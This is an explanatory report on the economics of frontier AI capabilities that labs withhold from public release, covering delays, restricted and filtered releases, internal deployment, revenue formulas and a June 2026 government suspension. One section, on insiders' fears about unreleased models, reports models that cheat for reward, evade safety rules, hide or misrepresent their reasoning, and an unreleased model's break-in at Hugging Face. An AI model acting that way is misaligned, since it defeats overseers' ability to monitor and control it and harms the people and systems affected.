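# The economic value of frontier AI capabilities withheld from public release

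## What it means to withhold a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). These companies sell access to their models, but the model on sale is often not the best one they have. A capability counts as withheld when a company's model has it but the public cannot buy or use it. A company may withhold a capability for a few weeks while testers finish their work, or indefinitely.

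A company that withholds a model has paid to develop a product that it does not release. Whether this is a net loss depends on how the company makes money, what else it can do with the model, and who would bear the harm if a release went badly.

Companies have held models back for years, but the stakes rose sharply in 2026:

- February to November 2019: OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages from the smallest version to the largest, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text.
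- April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software, and kept it from general release, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* recounts.
- June 2026: Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release with safeguards around its most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.
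- October 2026: OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

### How a lab earns money, and what a model costs

*The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, sorts the income of AI companies into five streams: consumer apps, access to models, services for enterprises and governments, licensing fees, and indirect income through cloud computing and advertising. A consumer typically pays a monthly subscription for a chat application. A developer's software sends work to the model through an API, and the developer pays by the token, a short piece of text. A large organisation signs an enterprise contract that covers its staff, and often pays extra for heavy use.

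Customers pay one price per token for the text they send to a model and another for the text it writes. At its launch, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 for every million tokens of input and $50 for every million tokens of output, double the price of Anthropic's next most advanced model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). At those prices, a job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 20,000 tokens of corrections would cost $2 for the input and $1 for the output. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, may repeat such a step hundreds of times.

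In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 80% of it from usage-based charges, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the filing, gives third-quarter revenue alone as $16.8 billion.

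A fairly small group of customers accounts for much of this money. More than 1,900 of them each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September, and the top five supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. By contrast, office workers on Claude's enterprise plan who do not write code average under $75 a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The largest customers probably have large amounts of demanding work, which gives them the most reason to pay extra for a stronger model and to leave if a rival offers one first.

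Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model. Serving, also called inference, is the computation that produces each answer to a customer. A company pays for training before the first sale, and that cost stays the same however many people use the model, while serving costs grow with use.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spend only a small share of their research computing budgets on the final training run, which produces the finished model. Companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments to learn which of many plausible research directions work.

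Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving, against revenue of $4.5 billion. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the compute went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. On those figures, serving cost less than $3 billion, or under 19 cents for each dollar of sales, compared with 60 cents in the 2025 estimate. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two estimates may divide research from serving differently, but in both periods customers paid well above what it cost to run the model.

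A company that has already trained a model and has spare chips gives up a wide margin by not selling it, and it still has large bills to pay. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the filing. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, so it owes those payments whether or not its best model is on the market.

### Four forms of withholding

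Delay is the mildest form of withholding, and nearly every frontier model goes through it. A company tests and adjusts a finished model before selling it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary from AI Frontiers, noted that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Its example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but that the public would not see for months.

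Under restricted release, only customers whom the developer has chosen or vetted can use the model. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that let security professionals use the model to strengthen their defences, and then extended it to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply to use the current version, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These customers pay by the token, so a model under restricted release still earns revenue, though from a much narrower market.

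A company can also release a model to the public but block some of its abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Automatic filters check requests to Fable 5 and send those on certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The filters also redirect some requests about distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another. In Anthropic's early data, Fable 5 gave all the answers itself in at least 95% of its sessions. The company acknowledged that the filters would at first also catch some harmless scientific and security work.

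Most customers lose very little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Customers lose more in the blocked fields, where Anthropic's comparison gives scores only for Mythos. A security researcher without approval cannot buy the capability that matters most for the job, even though the underlying model is on general sale as Fable 5.2. Counting withheld models would miss this case, so it is better to count withheld capabilities.

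The last form is internal deployment, in which only the company that built a model uses it for real work, such as writing the company's software or running its experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". This definition leaves out models that staff use but anyone can buy. A model used only in safety tests is also withheld, but it does no work and earns no money.

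*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three ways that internal deployment differs from public deployment, besides the number of users: companies may configure the model differently, the people and systems that use it have privileged access, and its work is high-stakes. An internal model may be able to change the code that other AI systems depend on, or start training runs that shape its successors. Most regulatory duties take effect when a company releases a model externally, so outsiders know little about how companies use internal models. Stix and colleagues acknowledge "the significant information gap" in their own account.

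### Three causes

Mythos Preview is a clear case of a model withheld for safety. Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for general release, and it published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, even though it was not selling the model commercially. Two months later it released Fable 5, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the guardrails. The underlying abilities had not become less dangerous in the meantime. A decision to withhold a model for safety depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, so the reason for withholding it can disappear as the safeguards improve.

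A shortage of compute could also lead a company to withhold a model. The chips that serve customers are largely the same ones that could run experiments, and a bigger model usually needs more of them for each answer. A company with too few chips may have to choose between selling its best model widely, serving its existing customers reliably and training its next model. Franzen reports from the filing that Anthropic has at times sought more computing resources than cloud providers would supply. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The scarcity is real, but Franzen's account doesn't connect it to any particular withheld model, and its role in withholding is plausible but so far poorly documented.

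The remaining cause is a government order, which can block a model that the company has already decided to sell. In June 2026, US export controls cut off customers who already had Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval.

The reason for withholding a model affects what the company can do next. It can work on safeguards if the concern is safety, or buy more chips if it lacks computing capacity, but if a government is restricting the release, it can only petition that government. These reasons can overlap, and commentators such as AI Frontiers add a competitive motive, the wish to deny rivals a useful tool. Outsiders usually know only the reason the company gives, and a company has some incentive to attribute a delay to caution when the real cause is a lack of capacity.

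### Models that may never go on sale

All of this assumes that general release comes eventually, which some insiders doubted in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

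The sources gave technical reasons. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. More capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the newest internal models show less of this reasoning and sometimes produce a misleading version. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of these concerns.

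OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how widely the staff of either company share the view. The claim about stronger models is better supported because their work is already public. With the help of a research version of Claude that is not on sale, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

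The claim that release may never be safe is harder to judge. Mythos is a reason for scepticism, since Anthropic went from calling such a model too dangerous for the public to selling a version of it in under three months. But the worry about Mythos was chiefly misuse by customers, which filtering their requests addresses fairly well. Filtering does much less about what the people who spoke to Axios fear, which is models that their own developers cannot control. Anthropic concedes as much in its reply, because a model that its developers cannot control is also a danger inside the company. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

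Mills also writes that some people in the field favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies, with outsiders benefiting through products for business, science and mathematics. A company could then earn money from a model that nobody else uses directly.

### Private value and social value

A model's private value is what it is worth to the firm that owns it, while its social value is what it is worth to everyone, including the firm, its customers and people who deal with neither. The two differ because a sale also affects people other than the seller. Users usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, a difference economists call consumer surplus. People outside the transaction may also bear costs or receive benefits, called externalities, such as the harm from a cyberattack carried out with a model's help.

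The value of releasing a model can differ between the firm and society, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that a month of general release would earn a firm $100 million in profit, give users $300 million in consumer surplus and cause $600 million of expected damage to third parties, none of which the firm would have to pay for. Release would be worth $100 million to the firm and minus $200 million to society. Now suppose that the damage is only $50 million, and that the firm can gain $150 million a month, entirely at its rivals' expense, by keeping the model to itself. Release would then be worth $350 million to society, but the firm would prefer to wait because it would make $50 million more that month by withholding the model.

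Law and insurance narrow the gap by making firms pay for some of the harm they cause. According to Franzen's summary, Anthropic's filing warns that a severe enough AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's ability to cover it. Victims bear any losses beyond what a firm and its insurers can pay. Corporate form may also help a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated public purpose. This duty leaves directors considerable room to decide how much weight to give each interest.

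For the firm, a withheld model can create or lose value in these ways:

- The firm loses the sales that general release would have brought, and some of those customers may settle with a rival.
- Restricted release recovers part of that revenue from a few approved buyers.
- The firm's researchers can use the model to build its successor sooner.
- The firm can sell what the model produces, such as software or a scientific discovery, without selling the model.
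- Rivals cannot distil a model whose outputs they never see, so the firm may keep its capability lead for longer.
- The firm avoids lawsuits and damage to its reputation from misuse by customers.
- Waiting has option value, because the firm can still release the model later, when it knows more, and can hardly undo a release that goes wrong.
- Investors may pay more for a company that they believe has strong models in reserve.

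For everyone else, the gains and losses are of other kinds:

- Would-be users go without the consumer surplus that the model would have given them.
- Workers whose tasks the model could take over keep those tasks for longer, and workers whom it would have helped wait for the help.
- People outside the transaction escape some accidents and attacks, and defenders gain time to repair weak systems.
- The public and its regulators see less of what the strongest models can do, while the few companies that own them gain power over everyone who lacks them.

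## Revenue lost when a release is delayed

A firm that delays a model loses the profit that the model would have added, which can be far less than what customers would have paid for it. Some of those customers already buy the firm's older models and will keep buying them during the delay. The firm also avoids the cost of serving the new model. For each month of delay, the loss is:

*extra profit = sales of the new model − sales it takes from the firm's older models − the rise in serving costs*

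A delayed release can cost a firm much less than the new model's expected sales. Suppose, for example, that a new model would bring in $500 million a month, but customers would otherwise have spent $300 million of that on the firm's older models. Releasing it would raise the firm's total sales by $200 million a month. If the new model also adds $100 million a month to serving costs because it needs more chips for each answer, a month of delay costs the firm $100 million, a fifth of the model's sales. Training costs and long infrastructure contracts are left out because the firm pays for them either way.

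The relevant serving cost is the price of the extra chips, which can be well above the average. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic met part of its demand in the third quarter of 2026 with short-term computing contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. A firm that has to buy chips at such prices, or take them from other work, loses less profit by delaying a release than its average margin suggests.

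New versions can also come with lower prices for people who would have bought anyway. Nolan reports that price cuts introduced with new versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### Two clocks

A new model earns extra profit because it can do things that rival models cannot, and that advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. If the extra profit starts at $100 million a month and halves every six months, it totals about $866 million over the model's life. The effect of a three-month delay on this total depends on when the halving begins.

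Rivals may catch up through their own research, in which case the firm's lead shrinks even while the model is off the market. After a three-month delay, the model starts out earning $71 million a month instead of $100 million, and the firm never recovers the $254 million it would have earned in the meantime, which is 29% of lifetime profit.

Alternatively, rivals may catch up only by studying the released product, for example through distillation. In that case, the delay doesn't shorten the firm's lead. The firm earns the same profits three months later and loses only the value of receiving the money sooner. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, the delay costs about 2.5% of lifetime profit, or roughly $20 million.

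One formula covers both cases. For a delay of *D* years, a discount rate *r*, and a lead that erodes at a yearly rate *a* while the model is still unreleased:

*share of lifetime profit lost = 1 − e^(−(a + r)D)*

If the lead halves every six months, *a* is 1.39, and if it starts to erode only at release, *a* is zero. Real leads probably erode in both ways, and *a* includes only the erosion that happens with calendar time, regardless of the release date. The table applies the formula to the invented example. Every column is discounted at 10%, which raises the 29% to 31%.

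| Length of delay | Lead runs by the calendar | Half of the erosion waits for release | Lead waits for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 31% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 52% | 33% | 4.9% |
| 12 months | 77% | 55% | 9.5% |

The formula leaves out market growth. If demand doubles during the delay, the missed sales come from a time when the market was smaller, so the loss is smaller than the table shows. If the delay did not shorten a company's lead over its competitors, that lead would even be worth more afterward, and the company would have a reason to keep waiting. Companies that rush to release presumably expect to lose much of their lead as time passes, whether or not they release the model.

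The formula can also understate the loss. A customer that signs with a rival during the delay may build its software around the rival's model and stay with it after the better model is released. The firm also loses revenue at each later release if the delay pushes back every subsequent model. If the next model stays on schedule, the delay only shortens the time the delayed model is on sale before it is replaced.

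### How much revenue comes from new models

Anthropic's sales move quickly to its latest models. According to its October 2026 prospectus, models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. The amended filing has since raised the early figure for total revenue that quarter from $16.8 billion to $17 billion. Using the lower figure, recent models earned at least $13.4 billion in three months.

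A three-month freeze on new models would cost Anthropic less than this $13.4 billion, because much of the money came from customers who would have stayed on an older Claude model had nothing newer been available. An existing customer who moves from one version to the next adds to the 80% even if their spending does not change. If three quarters of the spending on recent models would have stayed with Anthropic anyway (an invented proportion), the sales at stake fall to about $3.4 billion, before subtracting any savings on serving costs.

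Many customers would probably have stayed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, has a half-life of six to twelve months, but expects the cost of switching supplier to last longer. Large customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their systems for testing and releasing software and complying with regulations, and that integration stays in place when the underlying model is replaced.

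The revenue figure also overstates what Anthropic keeps. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing counts sales through cloud companies' marketplaces gross, so revenue includes the cloud companies' cut.

Anthropic's revenue growth does not show how much the new models added. The company's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and $17.0 billion in the third. Some of the increase came from work that only the newer models could do, and some came from businesses that were adopting AI anyway and would have bought whichever Claude model was on sale. Separating the two would require a comparison with what those customers would otherwise have bought, and no public figure provides one.

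### How fast a model loses its market

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives better evidence of how quickly models lose revenue. It tracks weekly sales of individual models from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models from many companies. After its launch period, the median frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year.

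Its capability did not change in that time, and its price hardly changed. Flagship versions faced a comparable or better rival release more than once every two weeks. To estimate where the lost share went, Zhang and Zhang used older versions with unchanged prices as a benchmark, assuming that their appeal to buyers stayed constant. By this estimate, about four fifths of the loss went to rivals' newer versions. Between a tenth and a third went to the company's own newer versions, depending on how readily buyers switch between the same developer's models.

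The first-year accounting covers only 28 frontier versions, and its result depends on the minimum age set for the comparison versions. Rivals' share of the loss stayed between 76% and 90% with minimum ages from 12 to 45 weeks, but fell to 53% with a minimum of one year. Rivals are the main cause of the loss in all of these variants, though their exact share is uncertain.

The model behind these estimates treats a version's value as relative. Each buyer chooses the version that yields the most profit, given its capability, its price and how well it happens to suit the buyer's task. A version's share therefore depends on how its capability compares with that of everything else on sale. Zhang and Zhang measure capability from benchmark results, in standard deviations across the models on the market. They estimate that one extra standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about fifteen,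 and that the frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year. Their formula for the decline of a version that stands still is:

*yearly rate of decline = sensitivity of demand to capability × (1 − the version's share) × yearly growth of the frontier*

With their estimates, this rate is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.8. The accounting described above, which uses neither the sensitivity nor the growth rate, gives 2.6. Both are continuous rates, like *a* in the delay formula, so at a rate of 2.8, 6% of the original share remains after a year.

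It is less obvious whether the decline in a version's market share or in its revenue matters for a delay. A version that loses nearly all of its share may lose a much smaller fraction of its revenue, because the market is growing. On OpenRouter, paid revenue grew about twelvefold in the year after a typical frontier version's launch, and the median version's revenue fell by only 8%. Zhang and Zhang think OpenRouter grew faster than the market as a whole. If the market is instead assumed to grow at the rate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the fall is 67% to 78%.

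A company also carries knowledge, data and methods from one version into the next, so Zhang and Zhang separately estimate how long a developer's capability lead lasts after one of its releases puts it ahead. They find that the lead shrinks far more slowly than any single version's share, but their estimate is based on 47 such releases and has a wide margin of error.

The next table puts each rate into the delay formula, without discounting, and supposes that all of the erosion runs by the calendar.

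| What declines | Half-life | Loss from a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| A version's share of market revenue | under 3 months | 55% |
| A version's revenue, at large developers' growth rates | 5.5 to 7.5 months | 24% to 32% |
| A developer's capability lead | 12 to 17 months | 12% to 16% |

The middle row most closely fits a single model whose successor will arrive on time, and its range happens to include the 29% from the invented example. The last row fits a firm that expects its lead to carry over to its next models. The first row overstates the loss in dollars because it ignores market growth.

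The figures in all three rows may still be too high, because the data don't show whether a model's lead shrinks with calendar time or with time since release. Every version in the sample was on sale, so rivals could study it, and the decline after release may include catching up that would not have happened had the company withheld the model. Zhang and Zhang assume that the frontier advances at a steady rate whatever any one firm releases, and so assume that the lead shrinks with calendar time.

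OpenRouter's customers are also unusually quick to switch, and Zhang and Zhang expect revenue from enterprise contracts to decline more slowly. The average version on OpenRouter earned about $228,000 a week, while Anthropic as a whole earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming, 22 weeks in legal work and 38 weeks in health, so a firm that sells mostly to programmers has more to lose from a delay than one that sells to law firms or hospitals.

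Even on OpenRouter, buyers take time to switch models because they must test a new model on their own work and adapt their software. When the alternatives improve, about a third of the eventual shift happens within three weeks and two thirds within two months, so a delay of a week or two gives customers little time to leave.

### Choosing when to release

A firm whose model is still improving can release it now or release something better later. Zhang and Zhang analyse this choice first for a firm whose rivals' models do not change. The firm's internal capability grows steadily, the version on sale stays the same until the firm replaces it, and each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and setting up servers. A release wins few customers if the improvement is small and many if it is larger, but once the firm has most of the customers it can get, further improvement adds little.

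The firm should release when one more month of waiting no longer pays for itself:

*present value of the improvement from another month = profit forgone that month − a month's interest on the release cost*

Zhang and Zhang write this as *gG′(Δ\*) = r[G(Δ\*) − rF]*, where *Δ\** is the size of improvement that triggers a release, *g* the growth rate of capability, *G* the extra profit, *F* the cost of a release and *r* the discount rate. A higher release cost raises *Δ\**, so a firm that must spend more on safety testing will release less often, with a larger improvement each time.

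Suppose that releasing the current version would add $100 million a month in profit, that the release costs $120 million, and that the discount rate is 10% a year. By waiting a month, the firm forgoes $100 million and saves $1 million in interest. A permanent improvement of about $0.8 million a month is worth $99 million today, so the firm should keep waiting as long as another month of work would add more than $0.8 million a month. This threshold is very low because the example assumes that rivals don't improve. If the extra profit instead halves every six months, whether or not the firm has released, another month of work has to add about $12 million a month to justify the wait.

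Zhang and Zhang then add a competitor. In their release game, two identical firms draw on the same advancing research frontier. Each month, each firm either pays the release cost to release a version at the frontier or keeps selling its old one. The version a firm sells determines its market share, according to the demand estimates above. A firm's strategy sets its choice for every combination of the two firms' distances from the frontier, in months. In equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy.

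The firms end up taking turns releasing. When a release costs 0.4% of the market's yearly revenue, each firm releases six times a year, a month after its rival. At 0.6% to 0.8%, each releases four times a year, two months after its rival. At 4% to 6%, each releases little more than once a year, five or six months after its rival. Between 1% and 3%, the game has no equilibrium of this kind, because each firm's best response keeps changing the other's.

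They alternate because small differences in capability shift a large share of sales. In the calibrated market, a developer level with its rivals has 27% of sales. Its share rises to 46% if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead and drops to 14% if it falls 0.3 behind. The frontier advances 0.3 standard deviations in about three and a half months. On these estimates, a firm that stood still for that long while its rivals kept up with the frontier would eventually lose about half of its market share.

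A firm loses much less from a delay when its rivals wait too, so a testing period that applied to every developer would cost each of them less than the same delay would cost one of them alone. Zhang and Zhang also calculate that when a release costs 0.6%, two competing firms each release four times a year, while a cartel maximising their joint profit would have each release three times. The competing firms release more often partly to take customers from each other, which adds nothing to their combined profit.

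The game poorly represents a company that withholds a model for months because it is unusually strong. Both firms can always release at the frontier, so neither has a private lead, and neither learns from the other's releases. The game also leaves out accidents and misuse. Zhang and Zhang find that a planner who counted both profits and buyers' gains would want more frequent releases than competition produces, but this planner ignores harm to anyone else.

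### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's newest models off the market but not its other products. This is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on a delayed release, meaning an event outside the firm's control that changes only one thing.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to FutureSearch's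 *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

The models were off sale for 18 full days. If their extra profit halves every six months whether or not they are on sale, the outage cost about 7% of their lifetime extra profit. The loss was only about 0.5% if their lead did not shrink during the outage.

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged $127 million a day. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token, so a customer who moved up to it and used the same number of tokens would have doubled its spending. As a rough illustration, if customers responsible for a fifth of revenue had moved up at once, a generous assumption for a model three days old, the order would have cost Anthropic about $25 million a day in sales. The total would have been $460 million, around 4% of the quarter's revenue.

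The accounts show no such loss. Before the order, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, and actual revenue was $11.6 billion. Revenue might have been even higher without the order. The forecast, made within weeks of the quarter's end, was off by $0.7 billion, which is more than the loss in the illustration, so quarterly totals could not reveal a loss of that size.

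The slowdown that followed is weak evidence too. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. But Fable 5 was on sale for nearly all of the third quarter, so the order could have slowed growth only through some lasting effect, such as customers who left and did not return. Mowshowitz offers other explanations: customers disliked three of Anthropic's other recent models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, some worried about how Fable retains data, and demand may dip in the summer.

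Profits do not isolate the effect either. A week after Fable returned, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) still forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic instead reported an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan attributes the loss to expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, neither of which has much to do with the order.

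Estimates of the effect on Anthropic's value rest on judgement, because the company was still private in June and there was no share price movement to measure. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its forecasts from before and after the order. Its median forecast of annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, even though on 18 June it expected the outage to last until late July. It reasoned that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order did not affect.

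After the order, FutureSearch saw a one in ten chance that Anthropic's market value would be below $627 billion 90 days after its first public share sale. Before the order, this tenth-percentile estimate had been $750 billion. FutureSearch also lowered the probability of a share sale before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Its median valuation rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, but it attributed this to the high price of SpaceX's shares. Once the order was lifted, its tenth-percentile estimate recovered to about $720 billion.

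Most of that movement reflects the risk of government intervention rather than three weeks of missing sales. The order showed investors that officials could switch off Anthropic's main product overnight, a risk that analysts stressed in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). One analyst, David Linthicum, thought that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. A voluntary delay would not alert investors to the risk of intervention. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Department of War, which had blacklisted it in March and was moving its work to other suppliers, so the change in perceived political risk had more than one cause.

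The episode also differs from an ordinary delay because Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, so rivals had seen it and customers had begun to plan around it. A model that nobody outside the company has used gives rivals less to copy and disappoints fewer customers. An 18-day interruption also can't show the effect of a six-month one, since many buyers need more than 18 days to change supplier. Under the order, Anthropic lost its best model for almost three weeks and still exceeded its revenue forecast, with its older models on sale throughout. It priced its share sale on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast from June.

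## Selling a restricted model to a few approved customers

In the delay formula, a model earns nothing until general release. A developer can recover some of the profit lost to the delay by selling the model to vetted customers before then. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview for two months before it made a model of the same class generally available.

### Who could use Mythos, and at what price

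On 7 April 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to eleven outside organisations. Three were the big cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and two were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The others were Apple, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were to use the model for defence, for example by scanning their own code for vulnerabilities or simulating attacks on their systems.

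Much of the early use was free. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Spread evenly over the first 50 or so organisations, the credits come to about $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens. If serving the model cost 20 cents per dollar of list price, close to the estimated average for Anthropic's whole business in the first half of 2026, $100 million of credits would cost Anthropic $20 million in computing, plus any profit the same chips could have earned elsewhere.

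On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

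A week later, Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview at $10 and $50, a 60% price cut. Anthropic described the new model as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Fable 5, the filtered version that passes some requests to a weaker model, went on general sale the same day at the same price as Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input, output) | Version on general sale |
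|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Free credits, then $25, $125 | None |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements | Free credits, then $25, $125 | None |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users | $10, $50 | Fable 5, same price |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8, $40 | Fable 5.2, same price |

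The restricted model probably brought in a small share of Anthropic's revenue. If 200 organisations had each spent $1 million a month (an invented figure) on it, sales would have been $200 million a month, about 5% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter.

### How much more a cheaper model has to sell

A seller's profit on a million output tokens is the price minus the serving cost. Suppose, for illustration, that serving them costs $25. A seller charging $125 earns $100, while a seller charging $50 earns $25 and needs four times the volume to make the same profit. In general:

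*volume needed at the lower price ÷ volume at the higher price = (higher price − serving cost) ÷ (lower price − serving cost)*

The multiple depends heavily on the serving cost, which Anthropic does not publish for individual models. The table compares a seller charging $125 with one charging Fable 5's launch price and another charging Fable 5.2's price.

| Assumed cost of serving a million output tokens | Volume needed at $50 | Volume needed at $40 |
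|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| $25 | 4 times | 6.7 times |
| $40 | 8.5 times | No volume is enough |

Anthropic could probably sell four times as many tokens easily with a general release. In the invented example, 200 organisations each spending $1 million a month at $125 per million output tokens would buy 1.6 trillion output tokens, ignoring input. A seller charging $50 would need to sell 6.4 trillion, for $320 million a month, or about 8% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. If customers are willing to buy the model and the chips are available, selling it to 200 organisations at a high price is a poor substitute for selling it to everyone.

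A shortage of chips can reverse this result, because producing four times as many tokens takes about four times as much computing capacity. Opus 4.8 sold for $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5. Suppose the chips that produce a million tokens with a Mythos-class model could produce three million with Opus. Those chips would bring in $75 running Opus, $50 running Fable and $125 running Mythos Preview. A company with no chips to spare would earn the most by selling Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay $125 and serving everyone else with Opus.

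### Deliberately limited products

Companies often sell a weaker version of a product that costs them as much to make. Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee analysed this practice in *Damaged Goods* (1996). One of their examples was IBM's LaserPrinter E, which was almost identical to a more expensive IBM printer but printed at half the speed because IBM had added delays. The slow printer let IBM sell to people who would not pay for the fast one, without cutting the fast printer's price for everyone.

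The practice can leave both the seller and its customers better off, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer with no serving costs could sell its full model to 100 security firms, each willing to pay $10 million a year, and 1,000 ordinary businesses, each willing to pay $0.8 million. If it sells only the full model at a single price, it earns the most by charging $10 million, which brings in $1 billion a year, all from the security firms. Charging $0.8 million would attract all 1,100 customers but bring in only $880 million.

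Now the developer adds a limited version that refuses security work. It is worth $0.7 million to an ordinary business and $2 million to a security firm. The developer sells it for $0.7 million. At that price, a security firm would gain $1.3 million by buying it, so the developer has to cut the price of the full model to $8.7 million to keep these firms on it. The developer earns $870 million from the security firms and $700 million from the businesses, for a total of $1.57 billion. The security firms save money, and the businesses would gain too if the limited version were priced slightly lower.

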